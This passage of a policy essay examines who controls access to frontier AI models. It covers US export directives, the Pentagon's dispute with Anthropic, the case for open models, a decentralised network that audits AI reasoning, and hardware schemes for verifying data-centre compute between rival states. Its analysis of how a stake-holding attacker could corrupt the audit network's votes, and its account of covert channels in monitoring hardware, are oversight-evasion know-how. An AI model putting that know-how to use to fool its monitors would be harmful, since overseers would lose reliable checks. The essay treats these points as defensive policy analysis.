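The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which lets officials tell one company that it needs an export licence without changing the published rules. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The letter covered Mythos and Fable and applied to every foreign national, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Fortune reported that Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

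The department later let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of trusted partners, and on 30 June it withdrew the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable's ordinary users had been without access for 18 days.

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, though not under an order, and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The center, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, has a motive to criticise Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument.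 The paper also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The restrictions also split Trump's allies. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against abandoning the strategy meant to win the race with China. Chinese models had by then caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity, according to two evaluations cited by Axios. If so, delaying an American model keeps a dangerous ability from attackers for less time but harms the American company as much as before. Others welcomed the government's involvement but wanted fixed rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build against "a moving target".

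No fixed rules followed, at least in public. In August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), by Ana Maria Constantin of The Next Web. It had still not published the text in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly treating the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework outsiders could not tell if it did.

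On 29 September six companies signed a White House safety accord. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord covers how companies control their models but does not settle who gets to use them.

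### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The government is also a customer, and in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic over how it could use Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

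Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

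Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, without first giving it a hearing. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures she was reviewing. By then it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and it was relying on its lack of "trust" in the company. Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

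On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way under the second statute, by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but thought the company's motives didn't matter. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government no longer argued that Anthropic could change Claude once the military had it. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the 2016 opinion refusing to allow the seizure of Iran's internet domain, dissented.

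The ruling lets the department remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

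*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, defends the department with the serious argument that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. An army that had built its targeting or intelligence work on Claude would have good reason to fear a dispute in the middle of a war. But this is a reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the department was free to do and Amodei had offered to make easier. It does not explain why a contractor could not use Claude for its civilian customers' software. That measure used the government's position as a buyer to produce the chokepoint effect, much as American sanctions led European banks to drop a French judge.

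Neither party was neutral in every respect. Anthropic restricted how its models could be used, which was a policy judgment that a democratic government might reasonably want to make for itself. The government penalised one named company. The difference matters because a rule about uses can apply equally to everyone, and a customer who dislikes it can switch suppliers as long as there are several, but a company that the government has singled out has no similar alternative.

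### What a neutral gate would need

In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it wants officials to have the power to stop unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president temporary power to restrict a model, with clear requirements, mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Such a process would need published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and an appeal to a court to be neutral between developers and between the people who want to use their models.

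If the criteria were published, developers could tell in advance whether their models were likely to pass, and outsiders could notice when similar models were treated differently. Officials have a fair reason to keep some details secret, since a test of hacking ability may itself teach hacking. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, also told Axios that laboratories might "game" any benchmark. Schools deal with this in exams by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. The NSA could likewise publish the abilities it tests for and the score that triggers review, and let a judge with a security clearance see the rest.

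A deadline matters because officials can block a release by delaying it. The 30-day limit in the June order covers how long the government may have a model to itself before trusted partners get it, but not how long officials can ask a company to put off a public release. A useful deadline would also come with a rule for what happens when officials miss it. If the restriction lapses, they have to hurry, but a dangerous model may be released because a laboratory was short of staff. If the restriction continues, they can block a company by doing nothing. A middle course is to let the restriction lapse unless a court extends it.

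Officials should write down their reasons before they act, since reasons given afterwards may only be excuses. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, told the D.C. Circuit that in the Anthropic case the decision came first and the rationale followed, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it. The former officials said that a specific threat should have been identified, the consequences weighed and alternatives considered first.

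The same case shows that a slow appeal offers little protection. Anthropic went to the D.C. Circuit on 9 March and got its ruling 200 days later. The designation stayed in force throughout because the court refused in April to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. Courts often defer to the government in this way. An override by Congress would be an even weaker check. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so an override would usually need two-thirds of both chambers.

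Here is how the existing American procedures compare:

| Procedure | Published criteria | Deadline | Written reasons | Appeal to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early review under the June order | No, the test is classified and the framework unpublished | 30 days for early access, none for a request to delay release | Officials share results "as appropriate" | The order creates no enforceable rights |
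| Export letter to one company | None for AI models in June | None | In a letter that the government did not publish | Export law rules out most challenges |
| Supply chain designation | Yes, in the statutes | None that delayed it in Anthropic's case | Yes, but mostly after the announcement | Yes, but it took 200 days |

None of them meets all four conditions. CAISI already tests models and has agreements with their makers, but it has no power to approve or refuse a release, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter to Anthropic. The auditors under the White House accord will work for the companies that hire them.

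The European Union's Digital Markets Act is a partial precedent for deciding access to AI models. Under the act, the European Commission uses published thresholds to name large technology companies as gatekeepers. It has 45 working days to decide and must give reasons, and the companies can appeal to the EU's courts. The act forbids gatekeepers to favour their own services in various ways. But as adopted in 2022, it did not list AI models among the services it covers, and it does not address whether a model is safe to release.

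The US Food and Drug Administration decides that kind of question about medicines. It publishes the evidence it requires, works to target dates and explains its refusals to applicants, who can challenge them in court. Its target for a standard review is ten months, by which time a frontier model is usually out of date. A body controlling access to AI models would have to do the same work in weeks, with staff who understand the models as well as their developers do.

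## Can open models and decentralised networks replace the intermediary?

A company or agency that controls access to an AI model has power only because it can withhold that access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them freely, and neither the developer nor an official can take the copies back. If Claude Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the Commerce Department's letter in June could not have cut off its users. Some people conclude that having no gatekeeper would be better than designing a fair one.

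### The case for having nobody in charge

Konwinski takes the internet as his model. Telecommunications and computing companies had strong reasons to want the early internet closed. He argues that it stayed open because of decisions by particular people. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let separate networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Konwinski thinks AI is becoming more closed. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and universities that did much of the early research can hardly use the systems that grew out of it.

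His remedy is a research commons, a shared institution with its own compute, staff and access to leading models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it, and scientists could work near the frontier without joining one of a few secretive laboratories. He concedes it would never match the largest laboratories' budgets, but he hopes scarcity would push researchers towards methods those laboratories overlook. The commons would widen access, but somebody would still have to decide which scientists got the compute, so it would be an intermediary too.

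Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) against leaving advanced AI to the government and a few laboratories. He works on AI safety and accepts that the dangers are real, but he points out that there were also real Soviet spies during the McCarthy period, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. He thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case. He also doubts that anyone can reach a decentralised future by centralised means, since violent revolutions often end in authoritarian governments.

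In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute compares a world with many AI powers to a world with one. The institute is a non-profit that funds some of the technologies she recommends. She grants that with many powers, more people could launch catastrophic attacks and there would be a constant risk that one power would try to take over. But she thinks people have neglected the dangers of a single power. Ruthless people would compete to run it, rivals who expected it to win might attack first, and it would probably test its AI less thoroughly than a field of competitors would. She claims only that the world of many powers deserves more study, and the dangers she lists support that claim, though they don't show which world is more dangerous.

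These arguments against concentrating power do not show that a system with nobody in charge could do an intermediary's work, such as checking whether an AI system is reliable.

### A network that audits AI

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose a network that would check the reasoning some models write out before they answer, without relying on a central auditor. Checking the reasoning matters because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one example, two models score a patient's risk of stroke and both correctly arrive at 2, but one has confused the patient's age with his weight and skipped a rule, so it might score the next patient incorrectly.

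A company submits its model's reasoning and pays a fee. Software mixes the submission with other companies' submissions to hide whose it is and cuts it into pieces that range from the overall strategy down to single calculations. Ordinary programs check the calculations, language models check most of the reasoning, and human experts make the hardest judgments. Huang and colleagues expect programs to handle 60 to 70% of the pieces for a cent or less each, and people to handle 5 to 10% at $1 to $10 each. No auditor sees the whole text, which protects the company's trade secrets but makes it easier to miss errors that span several pieces.

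Auditors register by staking tokens, a deposit of digital money that the network can confiscate. Human experts also have to show credentials. For each piece, the software draws a committee at random, and an auditor with twice the stake is twice as likely to be chosen. As in the lottery for access to a model, members commit to hidden votes before revealing them, so nobody can copy anyone else. A piece passes if members with at least 66% of the committee's stake approve it. The whole text passes only if every step on the path to the answer passes.

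The network then pays the auditors. In one worked example, an auditor who agrees with the committee's verdict earns 6 tokens. One who disagrees has a 20 to 50% chance of losing 8, depending on their record. Even at 50%, an honest expert who is wrong 30% of the time can expect to earn 3 tokens per piece (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8). At the same rate, someone who always votes against the verdict can expect to lose 4.

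Human experts settle disputes between the other auditors and hear appeals from companies that challenge a verdict. The evidence stays on a blockchain for anyone to inspect. However, Huang and colleagues do not explain how an appeal would work, and their published software interface has functions for voting, paying and fining but none for appealing. Changes to the rules go to a vote weighted by stake.

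### What the experiments measured

The accuracy figures come from an earlier paper in which Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced *TRUST*. They used 200 questions with reasoning steps already marked right or wrong. TRUST reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among models and 67.7% for the best single model. When they flipped 20% of the votes to imitate corrupt auditors, TRUST fell to 63.4% and the majority vote to 61.4%. On these figures, TRUST's advantage over the majority vote shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0, although Huang and colleagues say it widens as corruption rises. The margin of variation on TRUST's score was 3.8.

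Another test measured favouritism. The most accurate single auditor, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was right 60.9% of the time, but its approval rate was 44 percentage points higher for its own reasoning than for another model's. TRUST, which hides whose reasoning is under review, showed no such bias but was right only 34.1% of the time.

Fifteen doctoral students also checked the reasoning on ten school mathematics problems. By themselves they scored 0.77 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Working with models and programs in TRUST, they scored 0.89. (The 2026 paper reports the same score but counts 30 participants.) When the software split the reasoning at random or into fixed lengths, instead of by its logic, the score fell to 0.40. The result therefore depends heavily on how the reasoning is split, and no committee votes on that. Huang and colleagues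 suggest using OpenAI's GPT-4 or a specially trained model for part of this work, and the supplier of either model would be an intermediary.

In the most encouraging result, the rate of harmful actions by AI agents fell from 8.2% to 0.4% when the agents had to get the network's approval before sensitive actions, such as deleting files or transferring money. But the comparison was with unsupervised agents, so a single ordinary supervisor might have done as well.

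### What an attacker with a large stake could do

Huang and colleagues say TRUST reaches correct verdicts even if up to 30% of its human auditors are malicious. Their proof assumes that auditors make mistakes independently and that the language-model auditors are never malicious. But language models check between a quarter and a third of the pieces, and an attacker could register malicious ones.

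Suppose an attacker has 30% of the stake, spread over many accounts, and each committee has five members with equal stakes. Three approvals make up only 60% of the committee's stake, so a piece needs four, and two hostile votes can block it. The attacker gets at least two of the five seats 47% of the time. If a rival's answer depends on ten such pieces, it has less than a 1% chance of passing at the first attempt, even if every honest auditor votes correctly. To approve a bad piece without help from honest auditors' mistakes, the attacker needs at least four seats, and gets them only 3% of the time. Sabotaging a competitor is therefore much easier than getting a bad model through. An attacker with most of the stake could also vote to change the rules.

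Keeping the stake in one account could be even more effective, because stake affects both who joins a committee and how much each vote counts. If one account has 10% of all the stake and the others have 0.1% each, the large account gets onto about 41% of five-member committees. On those committees it has 96% of the voting weight, so it decides the result alone. Huang and colleagues mention a cap on stakes, which would prevent this but not stop an attacker who used many accounts.

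Panels of people would struggle even without a large attacker. Huang and colleagues calculate that five experts would correctly pass 84.7% of sound pieces if honest experts were wrong 30% of the time and a tenth of the experts were malicious. But their own formula gives 39%, because each expert has a 63% chance of voting correctly and at least four of the five must do so.

The payments also reward agreement more than accuracy. If 80% of pieces are sound and the committees judge them correctly, an auditor who approves everything without reading it can expect 4 tokens per piece, which is more than the honest expert gets. The 2025 paper proposes catching such auditors with planted errors. The network would still depend on trusted people to write these errors, keep them secret and check the experts' credentials. The proof that malicious auditors lose money includes only their income from the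 network, but a company that needed a favourable verdict could pay them far more than they lost.

### Weights still need chips

A network like TRUST at least specifies who does the work, whereas publishing a model's weights does not provide the computers to run it. Small models are becoming easier to run at home. Allison Stanger, who wrote the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay about AI's architecture as a constitution, describes a new Nvidia laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion parameters, or weights. Stored at four bits per parameter, such a model takes up about 60 gigabytes, while DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 335 gigabytes.

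Barak looks back fondly on the hobbyists of the 1970s, who helped turn computers from corporate machines into personal ones. But he concedes that those computers were getting smaller, while AI is moving into ever larger data centres. Someone who runs an open model no longer depends on its developer, but for large-scale work still depends on a cloud company, which has to obey its government and can refuse to serve a customer. A decentralised network such as Gonka avoids the cloud company but still needs chips from the same few manufacturers. Stanger points out that even an AI agent on someone's own laptop may run under permissions that its maker can change.

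Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, expects computing power to concentrate because access to it depends largely on money, and worries that closed models may increasingly outperform open ones. He sees data that money cannot easily buy as a possible source of bargaining power. A country's public hospitals, for example, could pool their patients' records under a trustee and train a medical model that outperformed the frontier models in medicine. This might work in specialised fields, but patients would have to trust the trustee with their most private information.

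### Nobody can recall a released model

In July 2026 the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI, which has released an open model itself, focused more on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. OpenAI said it wanted open models within a national framework but did not explain how that would work.

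Both companies sell closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Supporters of open models also think the main strength of these models is that they can't be recalled, because no single company can decide who uses them. They have a point, since the power that would let a company withdraw a dangerous model also let the government shut down Fable, and no design can allow only one of the two.

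Amodei's claim is true whatever his motives. Konwinski replies that safety comes from correcting errors, and that openness lets more people find them. This works well for open software because people who run a flawed program usually want the fix, but someone using a model to make a pathogen does not want a safer version. Openness can help researchers find a model's dangers, but it cannot remove them from copies that attackers already have.

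Developers would therefore have to test an open model thoroughly before releasing it. A version of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months. A developer could fix or switch off a closed model that failed, but could not do the same for copies of an open model already in circulation.

The danger of publishing a model depends on its capabilities. Publishing one that is no more capable than those already available adds little risk and helps researchers and small companies. But if some technologies would let a few people devastate civilisation, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supposes, a single bad release might lead to catastrophe.

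Governments also have some control over open models. They cannot recall a model, but they can forbid companies to host it or use it commercially. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in July that Chinese models should have to meet the same standards as American ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". People would keep the copies they had, but these would gradually become outdated.

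### Networks that rest on mathematics

A network without an operator needs some way to check who is entitled to do what. Blockchains use digital signatures. Each user signs payments or votes with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This is safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum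 standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to switch to these standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

The statement does not mean that anybody can now forge signatures on Bitcoin or Ethereum, or even that those networks use the weak algorithms. People suspected they did because the new standards replace older methods, including the elliptic-curve signatures that blockchains rely on. In The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026), Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, offers what he calls "speculative best guesses" about the attack. The best published attack on an Ethereum key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Under one of his guesses, that would fall to about 2⁸⁵, nearly nine trillion times fewer. He thinks cracking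 a key would still be extremely expensive, so thieves would go after the richest accounts first.

Banks and cloud companies use the same older methods, so they have this problem too. But a bank that discovers a forged payment can often reverse it and freeze the account. A blockchain accepts a forged signature as genuine, and normally nobody has the authority to undo the payment. In a network like TRUST, a thief with the auditors' keys could take their stakes and vote in their names.

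Changing algorithms may also be harder for these networks, because developers, operators and users all have to cooperate. But the developers of several major blockchains described their plans on 3 December, the day after the US government urged organisations to speed up the switch. Some aimed for major upgrades in the first quarter of 2027, as early as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Blockchains that switch to post-quantum cryptography may have to switch again. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers, though the attack affected no system in use. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), Alex Pruden, head of the security company Project Eleven, said that institutions need to be able to replace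 their cryptography quickly. To do this, a blockchain would need an accepted way to decide when to change and what to change to. The more urgent the change, the more its users would have to rely on a few experts.

For now, two companies and the US government decide who learns which algorithms are weak, and users of these networks have to trust them that there is no immediate danger. The secrecy is reasonable, because publishing an attack before people have switched algorithms would help thieves. But the networks' appeal was that nobody would have to trust a company or a government.

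### Local control within limits

One compromise, which might be called bounded decentralisation, is to keep control local within limits set by a common framework. Stanger describes a version based on work by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford. Each community would have its own small AI system. A county historical society, for example, might run one that answers questions about old deeds and newspapers and cites the box and folder where each document is kept. The system would have a cap on its compute and would shut down after three years unless the society's board voted to renew it.

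Common rules would connect these systems. People could take their history to another provider, and they would have to prove who they were to use the most dangerous abilities. Stanger thinks public libraries could host many of the systems. The United States has about 9,000 public library systems, each under local control, and they already share catalogues and lend to one another without a company running the network. She estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

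Duettmann's favourite example of decentralised security also has a common framework. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood a hacking challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each part of the system can use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission for, so a hacker who takes over one part gains little else. But this works only because the kernel enforces the permissions on every part. The kernel is small enough that its developers could prove mathematically that it does so.

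This suggests giving the common body for AI a few narrow powers that outsiders can check, such as testing the most dangerous models before release and confirming that everyone keeps to the caps. It would also need to be able to enforce its limits on the strongest participants. Stanger's caps would apply to a historical society's harmless system, but a laboratory with its own chips could avoid them by declining to join. A useful limit would have to cover that laboratory's data centres, and its owners would be unlikely to accept one unless they could confirm that their rivals were complying.

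## Can rival powers check each other's AI through a neutral body?

Governments, like laboratories, have little reason to accept limits that their rivals may be ignoring. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, JD Vance, the American vice president, said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) quote this answer in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to illustrate how contested one-sided restraint is. Rivals who want a limit on both sides need *verification*, meaning ways for one party to confirm that another is keeping to agreed rules.

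### Why checking affects the concentration of power

Suppose the United States and China would both prefer that neither of them built a certain dangerous system. If neither can see what the other is doing, each must allow for the other building it in secret, and the safest plan may be to build it first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford University, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who would both gain by cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. Better checks can change this, as when new ways of checking missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union to conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

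A race also concentrates power inside each country. A government that fears a rival's secret project has a good excuse to merge its own laboratories, classify their work and put a few officials in charge. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from autumn 2026 in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But voters cannot easily insist on a slowdown if their government can reply that slowing down would only help China.

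Imperfect checks can still deter cheating. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, borrows a condition from cryptography. Fear of detection deters a secret cheat when the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. If the probability is 20%, the penalty must be more than five times the gain. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because the gain might be a lasting lead and nobody may be able to punish a state that already has one. The checks therefore have to find a secret project early, while other states can still respond.

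### A data centre that neither side controls

Harack and colleagues call the party that must show it is following the rules the *Prover* and the party that checks the *Verifier*. In a deal between the United States and China, each country would be both. A Verifier can use satellites and spies to estimate how many data centres its rival has, but these cannot reliably reveal what all the computers are doing. The Prover could show what they are doing by opening its records, but that would expose its model weights, its customers' data and perhaps its military plans.

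In the Oxford scheme, engineers from both sides inspect the Prover's data centre and then monitor it continuously, so that nobody can add a hidden machine or cable. As the computers train or run a model, the equipment sends the Verifier a record of the computation as a stream of commitments, digital fingerprints like those in the lottery, instead of the data itself.

The check happens in a facility that Harack and colleagues call a neutral mutually verified data centre. Both sides build, maintain and guard it together, and neither can read the data inside. The Prover sends in the original data in encrypted form. The Verifier sends in its tests, which can also be secret so that the Prover cannot train a model just to pass them. The machines recalculate the fingerprints to confirm that the data are the same, run the tests, report the results to both sides and delete the data. If the rule were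 that no model may give useful help with a bioweapon, the Verifier would learn whether the model had passed its tests without seeing the model.

Hardware in the Prover's data centre has to produce the fingerprints. Some AI chips already have *confidential computing* features, which let people run an agreed program on data they cannot read. But a Chinese inspector cannot confirm that an American-designed chip contains nothing else, because fully examining a finished chip destroys it. The alternative is to put simple, single-purpose devices on the cables between the computers. These do not need the most advanced factories, so the two sides could make them together. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design and install such devices in as little as several months, and that large-scale checks on data centres could be possible within a few years.

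The scheme can check only rules that a program can test. A rule that requires human judgment, such as one against helping criminal hackers, might need people to look at the data, which would bring back the risk of leaks. The scheme also cannot fully check AI that uses outside tools such as the internet, because data could enter or leave through them. This second limit matters more now than when the report came out, because AI agents, which rely on such tools, do much more of the work.

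Harack and colleagues say their arrangement avoids centralising power because the Prover keeps control of its own hardware and data. They suggest several neutral centres in different jurisdictions, so that the parties can repeat a disputed test elsewhere. Such a centre would also have far less to hand over to a government than SWIFT had, because its operators could not read the data.

### One request, from record to check

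Cankaya's design uses no neutral site. The Prover's confidential data never leave its building, even encrypted, and the Verifier checks a random sample of what the computers did.

The question arrives at the data centre over an optical fibre, and the answer goes out the same way. A device on the line, called a network tap, calculates a fingerprint of each batch of traffic and sends on only the fingerprints. It processes questions, answers and software updates alike. The fibre that carries the fingerprints out of the building splits in two, so both sides receive them and record the time. The Prover recalculates the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else. It then stores the question and answer, and logs which fingerprints cover them and which model gave the answer.

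Months later, the Verifier picks fingerprints at random, and one of them covers this answer. The Prover has to put the stored text, the log entry and the model's settings into an isolated room in its data centre. The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster confirms that the text matches the fingerprint, asks the same model the same question and compares the result with the stored answer. It then checks that the model is on an agreed list and that the rules allow this use. If all three clusters agree, a short verdict goes out to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the verdict only needs to contain the fingerprints the Verifier asked about.

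A Prover that cannot produce matching text fails the check outright. Other failures are harder to interpret. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the log may be false, but the cause may also be faulty equipment or small rounding differences in the AI chips' calculations. If the clusters' results differ, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how to investigate, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

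Checking a random sample of records keeps the Verifier's work manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a Prover misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰), however many records there are. If the Prover misreported only 0.01%, 3,200 checks would miss every false record 73% of the time, and the Verifier would need about 32,000 checks for a 96% chance of catching one.

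The main attraction of Cankaya's design is that it contains no chip that both sides have to trust. Nuclear treaty specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own chips and monitors everything the other side's chips send out. The parts that both sides have to inspect contain no digital logic. A fibre splitter, for example, is made of strands of glass fused together, and an inspector can check it with a microscope.

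A compromised tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the Prover converts the signal into electricity and then back into new light, sent at times the tap cannot control. Another splitter lets the Verifier confirm that the fingerprints came through unchanged.

The claim that the system needs no mutually trusted chips holds only if both sides guard the building so that no hidden cable or radio bypasses the taps. Each side also needs chips of its own, because Cankaya treats any chip that a party did not make at home as untrusted. The United States and China can both make simple chips, but most countries cannot and would have to rely on somebody else's machinery, as Kenya's researchers did in the joint tests of AI agents. Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks experts to find mistakes in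 it.

### Who did the inspecting in past treaties

Past treaties give some idea of who would carry out the inspections these designs need. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an arms control database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden to examine 99 mechanisms for checking compliance, from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by whether the inspectors came from the parties themselves, a new organisation that the treaty created, or an existing organisation that took on the job.

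Treaties between two countries used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties among several countries, institutions supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time. If each of the 99 mechanisms belongs to one of these two groups, the percentages can only mean that the parties supplied the inspectors for 58 of 61 mechanisms in two-country treaties, and institutions supplied them for 18 of 38 in the wider treaties. The figures count mechanisms rather than treaties, so a few detailed Cold War agreements may account for many of them. They also show what governments chose, which may not be what worked best.

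Two countries can inspect each other without an institution because each has only one other to watch. Under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A hundred countries inspecting one another would need thousands of such arrangements. A neutral secretariat avoids this by inspecting on behalf of them all, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

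For a deal between the United States and China alone, the precedents suggest that a neutral body would play a small part. The two powers would probably send their own inspectors and use their own machines. A third country might supply the third cluster in Cankaya's audit room or host a shared data centre, much as Algeria's central bank ordered the release of the escrow in 1981. The two powers might also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. All ten non-interference clauses in the dataset, and all seven bans on concealment, come from bilateral treaties.

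A deal like this could slow the race between the two strongest powers, but the countries left out of it would have to trust Washington and Beijing that the limits were holding. The two could also agree on rules that protected their joint lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI, has the two countries lead a coalition. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a wider treaty with a new inspectorate, modelled partly on the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The inspectorate would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection. They want automatic triggers because governments have tended not to demand inspections of violators backed by a great power.

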